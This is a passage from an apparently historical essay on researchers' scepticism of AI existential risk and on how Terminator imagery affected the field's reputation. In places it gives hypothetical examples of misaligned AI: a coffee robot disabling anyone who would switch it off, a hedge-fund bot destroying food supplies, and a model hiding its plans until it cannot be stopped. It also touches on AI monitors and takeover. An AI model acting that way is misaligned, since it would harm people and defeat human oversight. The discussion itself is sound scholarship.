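Ng described the fear slightly differently each time, from AI that turns evil to "killer robots", but it always involved a machine with bad intentions. To that extent, he was responding to the films. His point about timing also applies to a powerful machine with no ill will and a badly chosen goal, because that machine is centuries away too if human-level AI is. This would put the danger further off, but it doesn't refute the core argument, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky had both said that their case didn't depend on a date. The real disagreement was over whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet.

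Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, put Ng's point more strongly in an interview with Kruel. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) quotes him comparing proposals for specific AGI safeguards to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. The paper also quotes a reply to the Mars comparison. According to that reply, people are already spending heavily on more capable AI, so a better analogy would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe, drink or eat there.

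Rodney Brooks, whose former company iRobot makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was blunter than Ng. In Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), he wrote that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He said the Roomba had perhaps as much intention as any robot in the world, and it didn't know that humans existed. With spectacular luck, he thought, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in 30 years. He also wrote that people had been building winged aircraft for over a century before researchers got one to land on a branch as birds do, and that faster computers were not the main reason they succeeded.

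Brooks also cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, which found no difference between experts' and non-experts' predictions. He concluded that "no one knows, they just guess". That seems right, but if experts can't predict the date, Brooks had little basis for ruling out human-level AI in the next few hundred years.

Other sceptics gave much shorter timescales. Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, wrote in February 2016 that any risk of an "AI Apocalypse" was at least a few decades away. Muehlhauser (2016) answered in *Reply to LeCun on AI safety* that he and Bostrom had been saying the same all along, and that LeCun phrased it "as though he's disagreeing with someone". A year later, Castellanos (2017) reported in *Yann LeCun Says Machines Are Decades Away From Matching the Human Brain* that LeCun was still saying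 machines were decades from matching human intelligence.

Littman and Yoshua Bengio, who led a deep learning laboratory at the University of Montreal, challenged the idea of an intelligence explosion, which is part of the risk argument but not of *The Terminator*. Littman wrote in Live Science in January 2015 that a world where superintelligent machines enslave or destroy people was "purely science fiction". He also had technical reasons. According to Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, he judged "runaway intelligence" in light of the growth in computing power and the NP-completeness of problems associated with human intelligence. NP-complete problems are a large family of puzzles for which nobody knows a method that is fast on every large case. On the hardest cases, doubling a computer's speed may let it solve only slightly larger ones.

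This is a good but not decisive reason to expect diminishing returns from self-improvement. People manage with approximate solutions to such problems, and a machine could find much better approximations without solving the problems exactly.

*Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks* (V_V, 2016) excerpts a January 2016 interview in which Bengio objected that recursive self-improvement is "not how AI is built these days". He said machines learned slowly, from millions of examples, and improved only in very specialised ways. That fairly described the systems of 2016, but the risk argument was about later ones. Asked whether it was still important to think about the eventual consequences, Bengio said, "We ought to be talking about these things." He was more worried about people misusing AI, for instance in weapons or manipulative advertising, than about computers taking over.

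### No will to dominate

In December 2014 Oren Etzioni, chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, wrote that "the popular dystopian vision of AI" confused intelligence with autonomy. The University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as saying that expecting AI to start doing what it wants for its own purposes was like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. Ng similarly distinguished intelligence, which computers were gaining, from "sentience and consciousness", which most people he talked to didn't think they were on the way to building.

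These remarks are a response to the films but not to Omohundro's chess robot, which never invents its own goals. In May 2015, the blogger Scott Alexander complained that anyone who had read Bostrom would know that machines that don't create their own goals are exactly the problem.

Etzioni's distinction still has some value. Like Uther and Hayes in their replies to Kruel, he was describing tools with no lasting goals of their own, and Brooks thought that deep learning did nothing to give a machine "intent" or overarching goals. The objection holds only as long as people keep choosing to build such tools. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, expected them to, because he thought nobody would want a self-driving car that has opinions or asks for a raise. But a system without opinions could still pursue its instructions too single-mindedly.

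In a Facebook post in February 2016, LeCun described the danger as malice. He wrote that making robots that take over the world, "Terminator style", would require many stupid engineering mistakes, like building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. An AGI would have to be "specifically designed to be malevolent and unstoppable", he argued, and if someone did build one, people could build a specialised AI just to destroy it. He put the whole post inside a mock computer tag reading "not being really serious", but Muehlhauser thought he was joking only about the AI-destroying AI.

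Muehlhauser replied that he didn't know anyone who was concerned about malevolent AI. He quoted a mathematical statement of the actual worry by Stuart Russell, the textbook author. Suppose a system can affect *n* variables, but its objective depends on only *k* of them, where *k* is smaller than *n*. The system will often push the other variables to extreme values, because this doesn't count against its objective and may help it slightly. For example, a factory controller scored only on output would let pollution rise as far as extra output required. If people care about one of those other variables, the solution that best meets the objective may be terrible for them.

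LeCun repeated his point about motives in a question-and-answer session on Quora later that year. He called the will to dominate "a very human one" and said machines would have such traits only if people built them in. He also addressed control. City AM's *Facebook's AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity* quotes him as saying that "we would have to be very stupid" to let AI become an existential threat, and reports his view that a second AI could destroy a dangerous one, as a virus can kill a more intelligent human. Etzioni proposed a similar idea in Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* in October 2016: "AI guardians" that would monitor other AI systems. He wanted the idea to counter the image of AI in films like *The Terminator*.

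LeCun's defensive AI at least addresses the right problem. But he assumed that it would have the same computing power as the AI it was meant to stop, and Bostrom had argued that the first superintelligent system might get too far ahead for that to be true. Someone would also have to make sure that the defensive AI was safe, which might be easier if it could do only one thing.

In Axios' *Facebook's Yann LeCun* (April 2017), the interviewer asked LeCun about a scenario without malice, in which a hedge fund programs a bot to maximise returns and the bot finds that the best way is to buy up food and destroy the rest of the world's supply. LeCun answered that society has many checks and balances, and that rules and laws already stop profit-maximising companies from wrecking the economy. He said learning to build safe AI would take time, as it had with aircraft. This is a much better reply than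 the one about human drives, because LeCun accepts that a goal could go wrong and explains what would limit the damage. The main question is whether those checks would hold against something far more capable than a company.

LeCun has also denied misunderstanding instrumental convergence, after Russell criticised him over it in Vanity Fair. As the website Parlons Futur quotes him, he thought it relevant only in "a fantasy world" where people are clever enough to design superintelligent machines but "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them moronic objectives with no safeguards. His reply addresses the core argument. He and Russell agreed that a bad objective would be dangerous but disagreed about how hard it is to avoid giving one.

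Brooks had reached a similar position by September 2017. He distinguished machines that "do not share human values" from machines that actively dislike people, and rejected both ideas (Brooks, 2017). He found it implausible that a program could be clever enough to subvert human society while pursuing a goal people had set, yet not understand that it was causing those people problems. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a reply to this, because it implies that a machine could understand perfectly well what people wanted and have no reason to act on it. Brooks's point would hold if the machine's designers had managed to make it use that understanding as they intended.

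He also called it "a vain hope" to prove mathematically that an AI's goals match ours. People, he said, had lived for thousands of years alongside horses, which are stronger than us and have desires of their own, without "a single theorem about horses". But Bostrom was worried about AI that would be smarter than people, and horses have never been smarter than their riders.

### Not AI experts, and too much science fiction

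Several researchers objected that many of the people warning about AI were not AI researchers. Brooks wrote of "high profile people who are in tech but not AI". LeCun said that most of those who worried about a superintelligent AI reprogramming itself to remove its safeguards were not AI researchers "or even computer scientists". Naam collected LeCun's remark with others by Etzioni, Littman and Ng in *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (Marginal Revolution, 2015). He added that, as far as he knew, none of Musk, Hawking and Gates had worked substantially with AI.

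This was true of all three, and it was a reasonable reply to anyone who believed in the risk because Hawking did. But it doesn't answer the core argument, or even the film version of it. Experience of building AI helps more in judging how soon machines might match people than in judging what a machine with a given goal would have reason to do.

Journalists relied on the objection more heavily than the researchers did. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) contrasted an "anti-artificial-intelligence dream team" with "genuine A.I. researchers". The reporter asked Vicarious, a start-up Musk had invested in to keep an eye on the technology, what it was doing to guard against superintelligence. He found that it was doing nothing and took this as a sign that there was nothing to guard against. But a company's lack of precautions is weak evidence that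 it doesn't need any, and Vicarious's lack of them contradicted Musk's assurance that the leading AI companies had "taken great steps to ensure safety".

In the same article, LeCun partly defended Musk. He said that people had misinterpreted Musk's comparison of AI with nuclear weapons, though he also thought the comparison was exaggerated. He added that even if an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off, "we still need to think about it", and he recommended ethics panels like those that biologists set up before genetic engineering was widely used.

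Alexander answered Naam in May 2015 with a list of his own. Each person on it had to be either a professor at a good university with many highly cited papers or a well-respected scientist in industry, and had to have made several strong statements about a near-term singularity, extreme risk from superintelligence or both. His living examples were Russell, McAllester, Hans Moravec, Legg, Omohundro, Murray Shanahan, Marcus Hutter, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Richard Sutton and Andrew Davison. He also included Good and Alan Turing, who had predicted in the 1950s that machines would eventually take control.

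The list disproved the claim that no real AI researcher took the subject seriously. It is weaker evidence that researchers were worried, because someone could be included for expecting a singularity and welcoming it. Moravec regarded intelligent robots as humanity's heirs. Davison said he was mostly trying to state facts, although he placed himself outside "the super-optimistic camp". Omohundro and Legg were already part of the small circle concerned about AI risk. Russell was the most useful name, since a great many AI researchers had learned the field from his book. He also reported that senior people who had never expressed concern in public were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously".

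Alexander didn't want the list to suggest that the field had split into two camps. The sceptics kept saying that human-level AI was nowhere near and that banning AI research would be foolish, and Alexander and the leaders of AI risk research agreed. Both sides thought a few bright people should start on the problem without panicking. They disagreed about when to prepare, and about whether AI might advance too suddenly for anyone to fix problems as they arose. Alexander saw little sign that most AI researchers understood the possibility of such a sudden advance.

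This fits LeCun and Bengio better than the other sceptics. Brooks called worrying about intentionally evil AI "an immense waste of time", and Ng tolerated research he considered unproductive. Vika, a commenter on V_V's post, made a similar distinction, writing that Ng thought human-level AI was "ridiculously far away", while LeCun and Bengio thought it was far from imminent but approved of people working on long-term safety.

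Bengio seems to have been more dismissive among colleagues. David Krueger, who was already worried about AI when he joined Bengio's laboratory as a master's student in 2013, recalls him saying after *Superintelligence* came out that the concerns in the news arose because "people read too much science fiction". Bengio played down the concerns on Radio-Canada and sent the broadcast to the laboratory's mailing list with an article criticising the open letter. Krueger objected, and a thread of 66 replies followed, 11 of them from Bengio. Krueger best remembers the argument that whales have bigger brains than people but aren't superintelligent.

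The remark about science fiction gives a reason people might believe in the danger but doesn't address whether they are right. It may have been accurate about some newspaper readers, but Bostrom's book is a dry work of philosophy that doesn't argue from novels. The wording also comes from one person's memory, about a decade later, of a debate in which he took the other side. Bengio comes across as milder in his own account, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had thought it "a good thing that some people studied AI safety" but was content to carry on with his own research.

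### Harm to the field

Some researchers worried more about alarm over AI than about AI itself. Etzioni warned in 2014 that if unjustified fears led people to constrain AI, the world could lose advances that would save lives. Littman wrote that "we cannot let fear dominate the conversation or guide AI research". In 2017 Brooks complained about "chicken little" calls to regulate research and knowledge.

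LeCun worried that hype would drive away AI's funders. They had withdrawn in several earlier "winters", after researchers failed to deliver what they had promised. In 2013 he wrote that hype "killed AI four times in the last five decades". He was talking about exaggerated claims for AI's abilities, but a warning that machines may soon outthink people can raise the same expectations. In October 2017 he also asked journalists to stop putting pictures of Terminators on every article about AI, as The A.V. Club's *Facebook's AI head wants us to stop worrying about Terminators* reported.

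Ng wrote in 2016 that fear of "evil killer AI" was already causing policy makers "to misallocate resources to address a phantom", although he gave no example. He told the Stanford business school that the hype was distracting people from a more serious problem, the loss of jobs to automation.

This matters for how people should raise the subject, and here the sceptics had a point, which Alexander accepted. It doesn't affect whether the core argument is correct, because a warning can do harm and still be true. The sceptics were less fair in assuming that concern about AI meant hostility to it. Bostrom expected enormous benefits if people managed to control the technology, yet Etzioni had complained that gloomy predictions often ignored AI's benefits, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell, in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*,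 compared this complaint to accusing nuclear engineers who study meltdowns of overlooking cheap electricity.

### The argument over Etzioni's survey

Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell were replying to Etzioni's article "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity", which MIT Technology Review published on 20 September 2016. Etzioni objected that Bostrom's main source on when human-level AI would arrive was a set of opinion surveys, and he offered a survey of his own.

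AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that in March 2016 AAAI emailed an anonymous one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers it has recognized for sustained contributions to AI. The survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field" and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied.

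| Answer | Fellows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0 | 0% |
| In the next 10–25 years | 6 | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 54 | 67.5% |
| Never | 20 | 25% |

Etzioni counted anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon". By that definition, over 90 per cent of the fellows did not expect superintelligence in the foreseeable future, and he inferred that few of them considered it a threat.

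In their reply, Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Etzioni hadn't asked anyone about a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about one in their survey of the 100 most cited AI authors, and more than half of those who answered gave at least a 15 per cent chance that human-level AI would turn out "on balance bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Russell had answered Etzioni's survey with "more than 25 years", and Bostrom thought that the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. By Etzioni's reasoning, both of them would therefore have counted as unworried. Dafoe and Russell wrote that, by the same logic, people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change.

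They also denied that the two surveys conflicted. The highly cited authors' median date for an even chance of human-level AI was 2050, and superintelligence would come later, so most people who agreed with that estimate would have chosen "more than 25 years". They suggested that Etzioni's headline could just as easily have been that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligent AI is inevitable.

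Dafoe and Russell were right that a question about dates can't show how many experts see a danger. Their alternative headline also goes too far, since a person can expect something without thinking it inevitable. Their figure comes from only 29 people, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15. Etzioni had more replies and a better response rate, 41 per cent compared with 29 per cent, and his survey did find that a quarter of the fellows who answered thought superintelligence would never happen.

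In his interview with Scientific American that October, Etzioni said he had asked the fellows when a computer would be "as smart as people are in the broad sense", and he used their answers to support his estimate that human-level AI was at least 25 years away. But the fellows had answered a question about something much smarter than the best human brains, which they presumably expected later than human-level AI.

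Etzioni also conceded in that interview that it was "absolutely" possible for AI to spell doom for humanity over a thousand years or the indefinite future, but he said this shouldn't distract people from the issues of jobs and weapons. He told Inverse that malevolent AI was "a reasonable thing to think about" 50 or 100 years ahead.

MIT Technology Review printed Oren Etzioni's response below Dafoe and Russell's article on 2 November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous AAAI fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that Bostrom had accepted a private apology. He still thought his survey had contributed "unique data", and he agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He didn't answer their objection that he had never asked respondents about a threat.

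### Who has kept the same view

Bengio changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT, but Ng and LeCun did not. When hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement in May 2023 calling reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, Ng replied, "I have to admit, I don't get it." According to Fox Business' *Andrew Ng argues AI poses no 'meaningful risk' of human extinction*, he accepted that AI brought other risks, such as bias and job losses, but couldn't see how it could lead to extinction. That October he again called talk of extinction exaggerated, according to SiliconANGLE's *Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction is overblown* (2023).

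LeCun has continued to hold this view and make the same comparison. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun (2019) argued that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to a wish to dominate. Russell replied with the example of a robot that wants only to fetch coffee and disables anyone who might switch it off, which makes the same point as Omohundro's chess robot. The Next Web (2019) reported that LeCun gave five reasons for disagreeing. In 2023 he told the BBC that the idea of AI as an existential threat was "preposterously ridiculous", according to Digital Trends' *AI pioneer says fears of existential threat are overblown*. Business Insider reported that he told the Financial Times that films like *The Terminator* had conditioned people to believe in this threat.

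## How did the association with fiction become a professional cost?

Jokes about Mars and the Terminator could hold back AI risk research only by changing what people did, for example by putting a student off the topic or prejudicing a reviewer against a paper. Huw Price, co-founder of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has given the fullest account of how a bad reputation can have such effects.

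### The reputation trap

In spring 2012, while planning the centre with Martin Rees, Price told him that some of the issues it would study had a reputation for being "a bit flakey". Rees agreed, and said this was why the project was important, because serious risks might be getting too little attention. Price recalls this conversation in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), but he explains the "reputation trap", as he had called it in a 2015 essay, using cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can take place at close to room temperature.

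The trap starts when a subject gets a bad name, possibly for good reasons. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced cold fusion in 1989, other laboratories failed to reproduce their results, and physicists came to regard the subject as pseudoscience. The bad name then spreads to anyone who takes the subject seriously, including people who only want to look at the evidence. Able scientists with a reputation to protect therefore stay away. Those who remain can't change their colleagues' minds, because their colleagues already consider them disreputable and ignore their work. Price found the reasoning circular, since physicists ignored new experiments because they "knew" that cold fusion was pseudoscience, and they knew this because the earlier experiments had failed.

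Criticising the trap is also hard, because anyone who suggests that scientists dismissed a subject too quickly seems to be defending that subject. Price told readers who now thought him a bit flakey that their reaction was a symptom of the trap.

Price had concrete examples. Two Swedish physicists reported that a journal had refused to send their paper on the subject out for review. A physicist on the committee for an anthology of Australian science writing vetoed Price's own essay about the trap.

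Cold fusion is an awkward example of a reputation trap, though. In 2015 Price expected the field to become mainstream soon, largely because of a reactor that the Italian engineer Andrea Rossi claimed to have built. By the end of 2017, after a lawsuit and a demonstration in Stockholm, Price had little confidence in the device. Outsiders can't easily tell whether scientists avoid a subject because of its reputation or because it is wrong. Price accepted that reputation traps serve a useful purpose.

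If AI risk research was in the trap he describes, there should be evidence that some researchers hid their concerns, that others lost standing by voicing theirs, and that reviewers and funders rejected work without judging its content. Blaming *The Terminator* would also require evidence that the film, rather than something else, gave the field its bad reputation.

### Why a resemblance might be enough

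In *Terminator studies and the silliness heuristic*, a 2012 post on the Uehiro Centre's blog, Bostrom's Oxford colleague Anders Sandberg argued that people use surface features to decide whether a message is worth considering at all. They may call it silly because it sounds absurd or has no practical use, but also because taking it seriously would make them look foolish or upset people around them. A message that resembles a silly one will also seem silly, whatever its merits. On this account, AI risk researchers could seem silly just by reminding a listener of Skynet from the *Terminator* films, even if the listener didn't believe that the researchers expected such a system.

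Sandberg thought this reaction filters out a lot of nonsense but is unreliable for unprecedented events, because people have no experience to judge them by. He added in a comment that when a "silly" risk does happen, people sometimes admit they dismissed it but never that they laughed at it.

In his survey *AI Risk Skepticism*, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, thought it likely that sensational media coverage had given many AI researchers "Terminator-aversion", a conscious or unconscious tendency to equate every mention of AI risk with Hollywood pseudoscience. The paper has no data on how common this aversion is. It also says researchers might dismiss the risk because they haven't read the arguments, have met only weak versions of them, or have careers and stock options that depend on AI's unobstructed development. A dismissive remark to a journalist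 about killer robots could have any of these causes.

The same paper lists more than thirty insults that sceptics have used against people who worry about AI. Only two name a work of fiction, "Terminator-like fantasies" and "Frankenstein complex". Most of the rest accuse their targets of being religious, hostile to technology, mad or bad at science. The list isn't a representative sample, since Yampolskiy was himself one of the targets and presumably noted down what struck him. But it suggests that critics had plenty of reasons for contempt besides the film.

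### "Terminator studies" at Cambridge

People associated AI risk with films before the press took much interest in it. Yudkowsky wrote in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, the first response was about *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. Newspapers and broadcasters then spread the association much more widely, for example when Price, Rees and Tallinn announced their centre in November 2012.

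In a sober announcement, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) proposed to study "extinction-level" risks from human technologies, ranging from biotechnology and nanotechnology to extreme climate change "and even artificial intelligence".

BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* opened with a picture of the Terminator and explained Skynet before quoting Price. According to the article, the scientists thought it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns about "a potential robot uprising", but only the word "dangerous" was in quotation marks. Price's own phrase, in Newshub's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?*, was "a flakey concern". The BBC article gave his argument accurately near the end, quoting his worry about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us", although the Terminator picture misrepresented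 it. The article closed with a joke that the centre would open the following year, "survival of the human race permitting".

Fox News' *Terminator center to open at Cambridge University* described a centre for "Terminator studies" about threats from robots, but also listed climate change, nuclear war and rogue biotechnology among its subjects. The Next Web's *Cambridge University announces research centre to study the risk of robots* (2012) said the centre planned "(believe it or not)" to investigate robots taking over the world, "Terminator style", and credited the BBC for its information.

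Sandberg's post, which collected several of these headlines, explained how such coverage comes about. An old university studying wild future threats makes a good story, whether or not readers find it silly. Editors illustrate it with an image everyone recognises, even if the researchers have said the real threat is quite different. Other journalists copy the story and distort it a little more each time, and these distorted versions shape how the next journalist to write about AI sees the subject.

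Some coverage was different. Hui (2012) opened *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* by asking whether a computer takeover was "just the stuff of science fiction", but answered that Cambridge philosophers and scientists thought the question deserved serious study.

Some readers did respond as Sandberg feared. In *Robot uprising to be studied*, a column for a local Canadian newspaper, Hill found three of the four dangers on the BBC's list "perfectly reasonable". The fourth, evidently the robots, seemed to him like science fiction and possibly "batshit crazy". The same founders, at the same university, had presented all four dangers in the same announcement, so Hill wasn't simply laughing at anyone who studies extinction. But the BBC's headline had already singled out the robots, and he might have laughed less at a plainer description of the same research. In The Hooded Utilitarian's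 *The Terminator Time Travels to Cambridge University to Study Nietzsche*, an English professor who studies superheroes congratulated the founders on being willing to look sillier than he did.

Similar coverage followed the Future of Life Institute's open letter in January 2015. Popular Science's *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015) complained that the BBC and the technology site CNET had written about the letter without quoting anyone who helped produce it.

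AI researchers' opinions mattered more for a career in the field than Hill's or the English professor's. Several gave theirs in BBC News' *Why Terminator*, an article about the film *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019). None spoke for AI risk research. Edward Grefenstette of Facebook called the idea of machines escaping human control "an unrealistic prospect", given how specialised AI still was. Joanna Bryson of the University of Bath said she skipped stories with Terminator pictures as she would adverts, and Neil Lawrence of Cambridge said he assumed they were clickbait. If many of their colleagues did the same, an article about AI risk with a Terminator picture would not have reached some of the readers best able to judge it.

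The same article gives a reason to doubt that the pictures did much damage by themselves. News outlets had used Terminator stills to illustrate fairly minor advances in ordinary AI research. Those researchers found this irritating, but machine learning still attracted more students and money than ever. A colleague could easily find out that a paper on image recognition had nothing to do with killer robots. AI risk research, however, really was about machines that might kill people, and it had fewer results to show anyone who looked into it.

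### A laboratory in Montreal

David Krueger has given the most detailed account of how a mainstream group treated someone who worried about AI. Before he joined Bengio's laboratory in 2013, he thought the experts might have good reasons not to fear extinction, or might look forward to AI replacing humanity. He found that most had hardly considered the question. He kept quiet about his views at first, partly because he wasn't sure how people would react.

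The first time Krueger remembers the subject coming up was over drinks, when a labmate asked what would happen once AI became superhuman. He answered that it would "eat the earth" and that after that it was hard to predict. Everyone looked at him as if he were crazy. He tried to explain that the AI would probably want to colonise the reachable universe and would have a better use for the Earth's matter, but he thinks they still considered him nuts. They might have reacted the same way without any films about robots, because the claim sounds extraordinary however it is phrased.

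In the mailing-list debate that followed *Superintelligence*, Krueger wrote 21 of the 66 replies. In his first message he said that he agreed more with "the alarmists", though not entirely, and that public awareness was worth some distortion in the media. From then on his colleagues knew his views. He recalls that almost everyone he spoke to about the risk in those years openly mocked him, called him crazy or accused him of fear-mongering.

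Around 2016, when machine learning conferences began to include AI safety, most of the mockery gave way to polite disinterest. When strangers at conferences asked one safety researcher what he worked on, he would say he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say "That's cool" and describe their own research. When he asked if they were worried too, they usually said not really. He felt they were treating him like a member of a cult and changing the subject to avoid hearing about his beliefs.

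Krueger's account is one man's recollection, written about a decade later, after he had become a campaigner for the view his colleagues mocked. His first message to the mailing list, which he quotes at length, is less bleak than his memories. In it he wrote that the study of risks from very advanced AI was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". He also stayed in the field, took a doctorate and became a professor, so the mockery he describes was unpleasant but did not exclude him. His case doesn't show that nobody was driven out, because a student who heard the same jokes and chose another topic would have had no reason to write a memoir about it.

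The Terminator plays only a small part in Krueger's account. The account's clearest link to fiction is Bengio's remark that people "read too much science fiction". When Stuart Russell began to speak publicly about the risk, people around Krueger dismissed him despite his eminence, for a reason unrelated to the film. They saw him as belonging to "good old-fashioned AI", the approaches that machine learning had displaced.

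In *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a 2025 Transformer article, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared academics' attitude to the suspicion people feel towards someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". Krueger similarly had the impression that people thought he was in a cult. In 2009, Horvitz had likened talk of a singularity to the Rapture. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, Rees had made the same comparison and had placed Vinge and Kurzweil at or beyond "the visionary fringe". So some of the distaste was for what looked like a faith, with its own prophecies and converts, rather than for anything to do with the film.

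### What researchers left out of their papers

The best evidence of a professional cost is that some researchers have admitted to leaving the risk of extinction out of their work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) with three colleagues for an academic audience. In a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he explained that many of these readers would not have welcomed a paper that dealt fully with existential risk. The post revisits many of the same problems and relates each one to that risk. For example, it recommends research on honest AI because a model that can deceive people could hide its plans until nobody could stop it.

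Hendrycks and his colleagues adapted a paper to its readers, as most authors do. They still published it, but they gave up the chance to tell other academics their main reason for thinking the work mattered. Hendrycks was describing the early 2020s, when the subject was much more respectable than in 2012, so the pressure was probably stronger in the early period. He didn't say that his readers would have thought of films.

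In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) wrote that they knew of no technical research agenda that explicitly discussed existential risk from AI at length. They listed four historical factors that might have led to this. The fourth was that AI risk first became popular as a science-fiction trope and that recent media reports had relied on sensational fiction, "a deterrent for some academics". They didn't say how many academics were deterred or how they knew.

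Their other three factors have little to do with reputation. Existential safety affects so many people that it is hard for any single researcher to pursue. Computer scientists had no habit of writing about the harm their inventions might do. And most work that could reduce the risk also helps with smaller problems, such as the safety of self-driving cars, which authors prefer to write about because they are more concrete. A count of papers about existential risk would therefore miss some relevant work, including work by people who were not hiding anything.

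Krueger thinks the concealment went on for years. In *Diary of a Doomer*, his memoir of the field's change of mind, he writes that AI safety entered the mainstream in a "sanitized" form that left out the risk of extinction. Even in the 2020s "an aura of taboo remained", and worried researchers would drop hints to see how others reacted before saying more. This fits Russell's report in 2015 that some senior people were more concerned in private than they had said in public. Price's account also predicts this, because each person who stays silent makes the concern look rarer and riskier to admit.

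Some of the pressure to keep quiet came from people who feared for the reputation of AI as a whole. In his survey, Yampolskiy mentions a paper on how somemight deliberately build a malevolent AI. Senior researchers, worried about its effect on the development and funding of AI research, contacted its authors. Yampolskiy also lists an objection called "Keep it Quiet", which is that public discussion of the risk could bring on regulation or another AI winter. He includes the fear that important AI researchers might retaliate, but doesn't name anyone who had this fear or anyone who retaliated.

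### Students, jobs and money

The evidence that reputation affected careers is thinner. Krueger remembers that before alignment became an accepted topic, students wanted to work on it but their professors told them it was a waste of time. He had this conversation half a dozen times at every AI conference he went to. Some students probably did drop the topic because their supervisors disapproved. But Krueger, Hendrycks and Critch don't describe any lost jobs or papers rejected for mentioning extinction. Price gives more specific examples from cold fusion: a journal that wouldn't send a paper for review and a committee member who vetoed an essay.

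Krueger also writes that he had seen "the exact same thing" happen to deep learning. In 2009, a professor who gave him a short introduction to neural networks ended with the conventional wisdom that they didn't work. Students who wanted to study them met the same discouragement as those who later wanted to study alignment, even though nobody was comparing neural networks researchers to film characters. Professors evidently discouraged students from studying unfashionable topics even when those topics weren't associated with fiction.

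The early money came mostly from private donors. Bostrom's institute in Oxford owed its start to the philanthropist James Martin. *The misfit prodigy*, a chapter of the book *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, recounts a story told at the institute that Bostrom talked earnestly to Martin about existential risk and transhumanism, and that Martin was deeply engaged. So the themes that made academics suspicious may have appealed to him. The investor Peter Thiel also donated, apparently until 2015. *Timeline of AI safety* records that the foundation Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and greatly increased its giving from about then.

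Dependence on a few rich people is a weakness, but it doesn't show that stigma kept other funders away. Transformer reports that US federal agencies still have a "limited appetite" for alignment research, without saying why. A funding agency might reject a proposal because it sounds like a film, or because it doesn't explain what the researchers would do or how to tell if they had succeeded.

Cambridge's experience also suggests that the headlines did not frighten funders off, even from the people the press had mocked most directly. In 2015 CSER won a grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation for a project on extreme technological risk, part of which was about how reputation affects science. That December, three years after the stories about "Terminator studies", the University of Cambridge's *The future of intelligence* (2015) announced that the Leverhulme Trust had given the university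 £10 million for a new centre on AI. Price became the centre's academic director. The centre's subject was wider than catastrophic risk, and few other groups had Cambridge's name and the Astronomer Royal behind them, so smaller organisations may have fared worse.

### Other reasons for the same result

Early AI risk research would have produced few papers and won few grants even if everyone had respected it. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* points out that the field's early ideas had neither a formal framework nor observations to support them. A machine learning researcher persuaded by Omohundro's 2008 talk would have found it hard to choose a first experiment.

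Krueger blames stigma for a good deal, but thinks the usefulness of alignment methods made a bigger difference. In *Diary of a Doomer* he dates the surge of interest in alignment to 2020, when large language models such as GPT-3 had abilities that people found difficult to draw out. Alignment methods became commercially valuable because they made the models do what users wanted. Journalists were still using pictures of the Terminator when interest surged, which suggests that the film had not been the main obstacle.

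Expectations about timing mattered too. In *Facing AI extinction*, a 2023 New Scientist article, Krueger gave "cultural and historical" reasons why researchers dismissed the risk. By 2012, after several waves of hype had come to nothing, most had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded in replicating human intelligence and worked on narrower tasks such as driving. They were too quick to treat outsiders as ignorant and the outsiders' worries as science fiction. On this account, calling the worries "science fiction" was partly a way of saying that human-level AI was too far off to think about. Krueger himself hadn't expected it in his lifetime until he learned about deep learning.

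AI risk researchers also kept themselves apart from mainstream machine learning. In 2023 Krueger asked some who worked outside universities why they didn't publish in the field's usual venues. According to Transformer's summary, they said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, or were too busy and didn't want to. None mentioned hostile reviewers. Many of these researchers published on LessWrong instead, alongside posts on transhumanism and confident claims about how rational machines would behave. Krueger warned on the forum that this led some established academics to place its users on the peak of "mount stupid", where people know least and are most certain.

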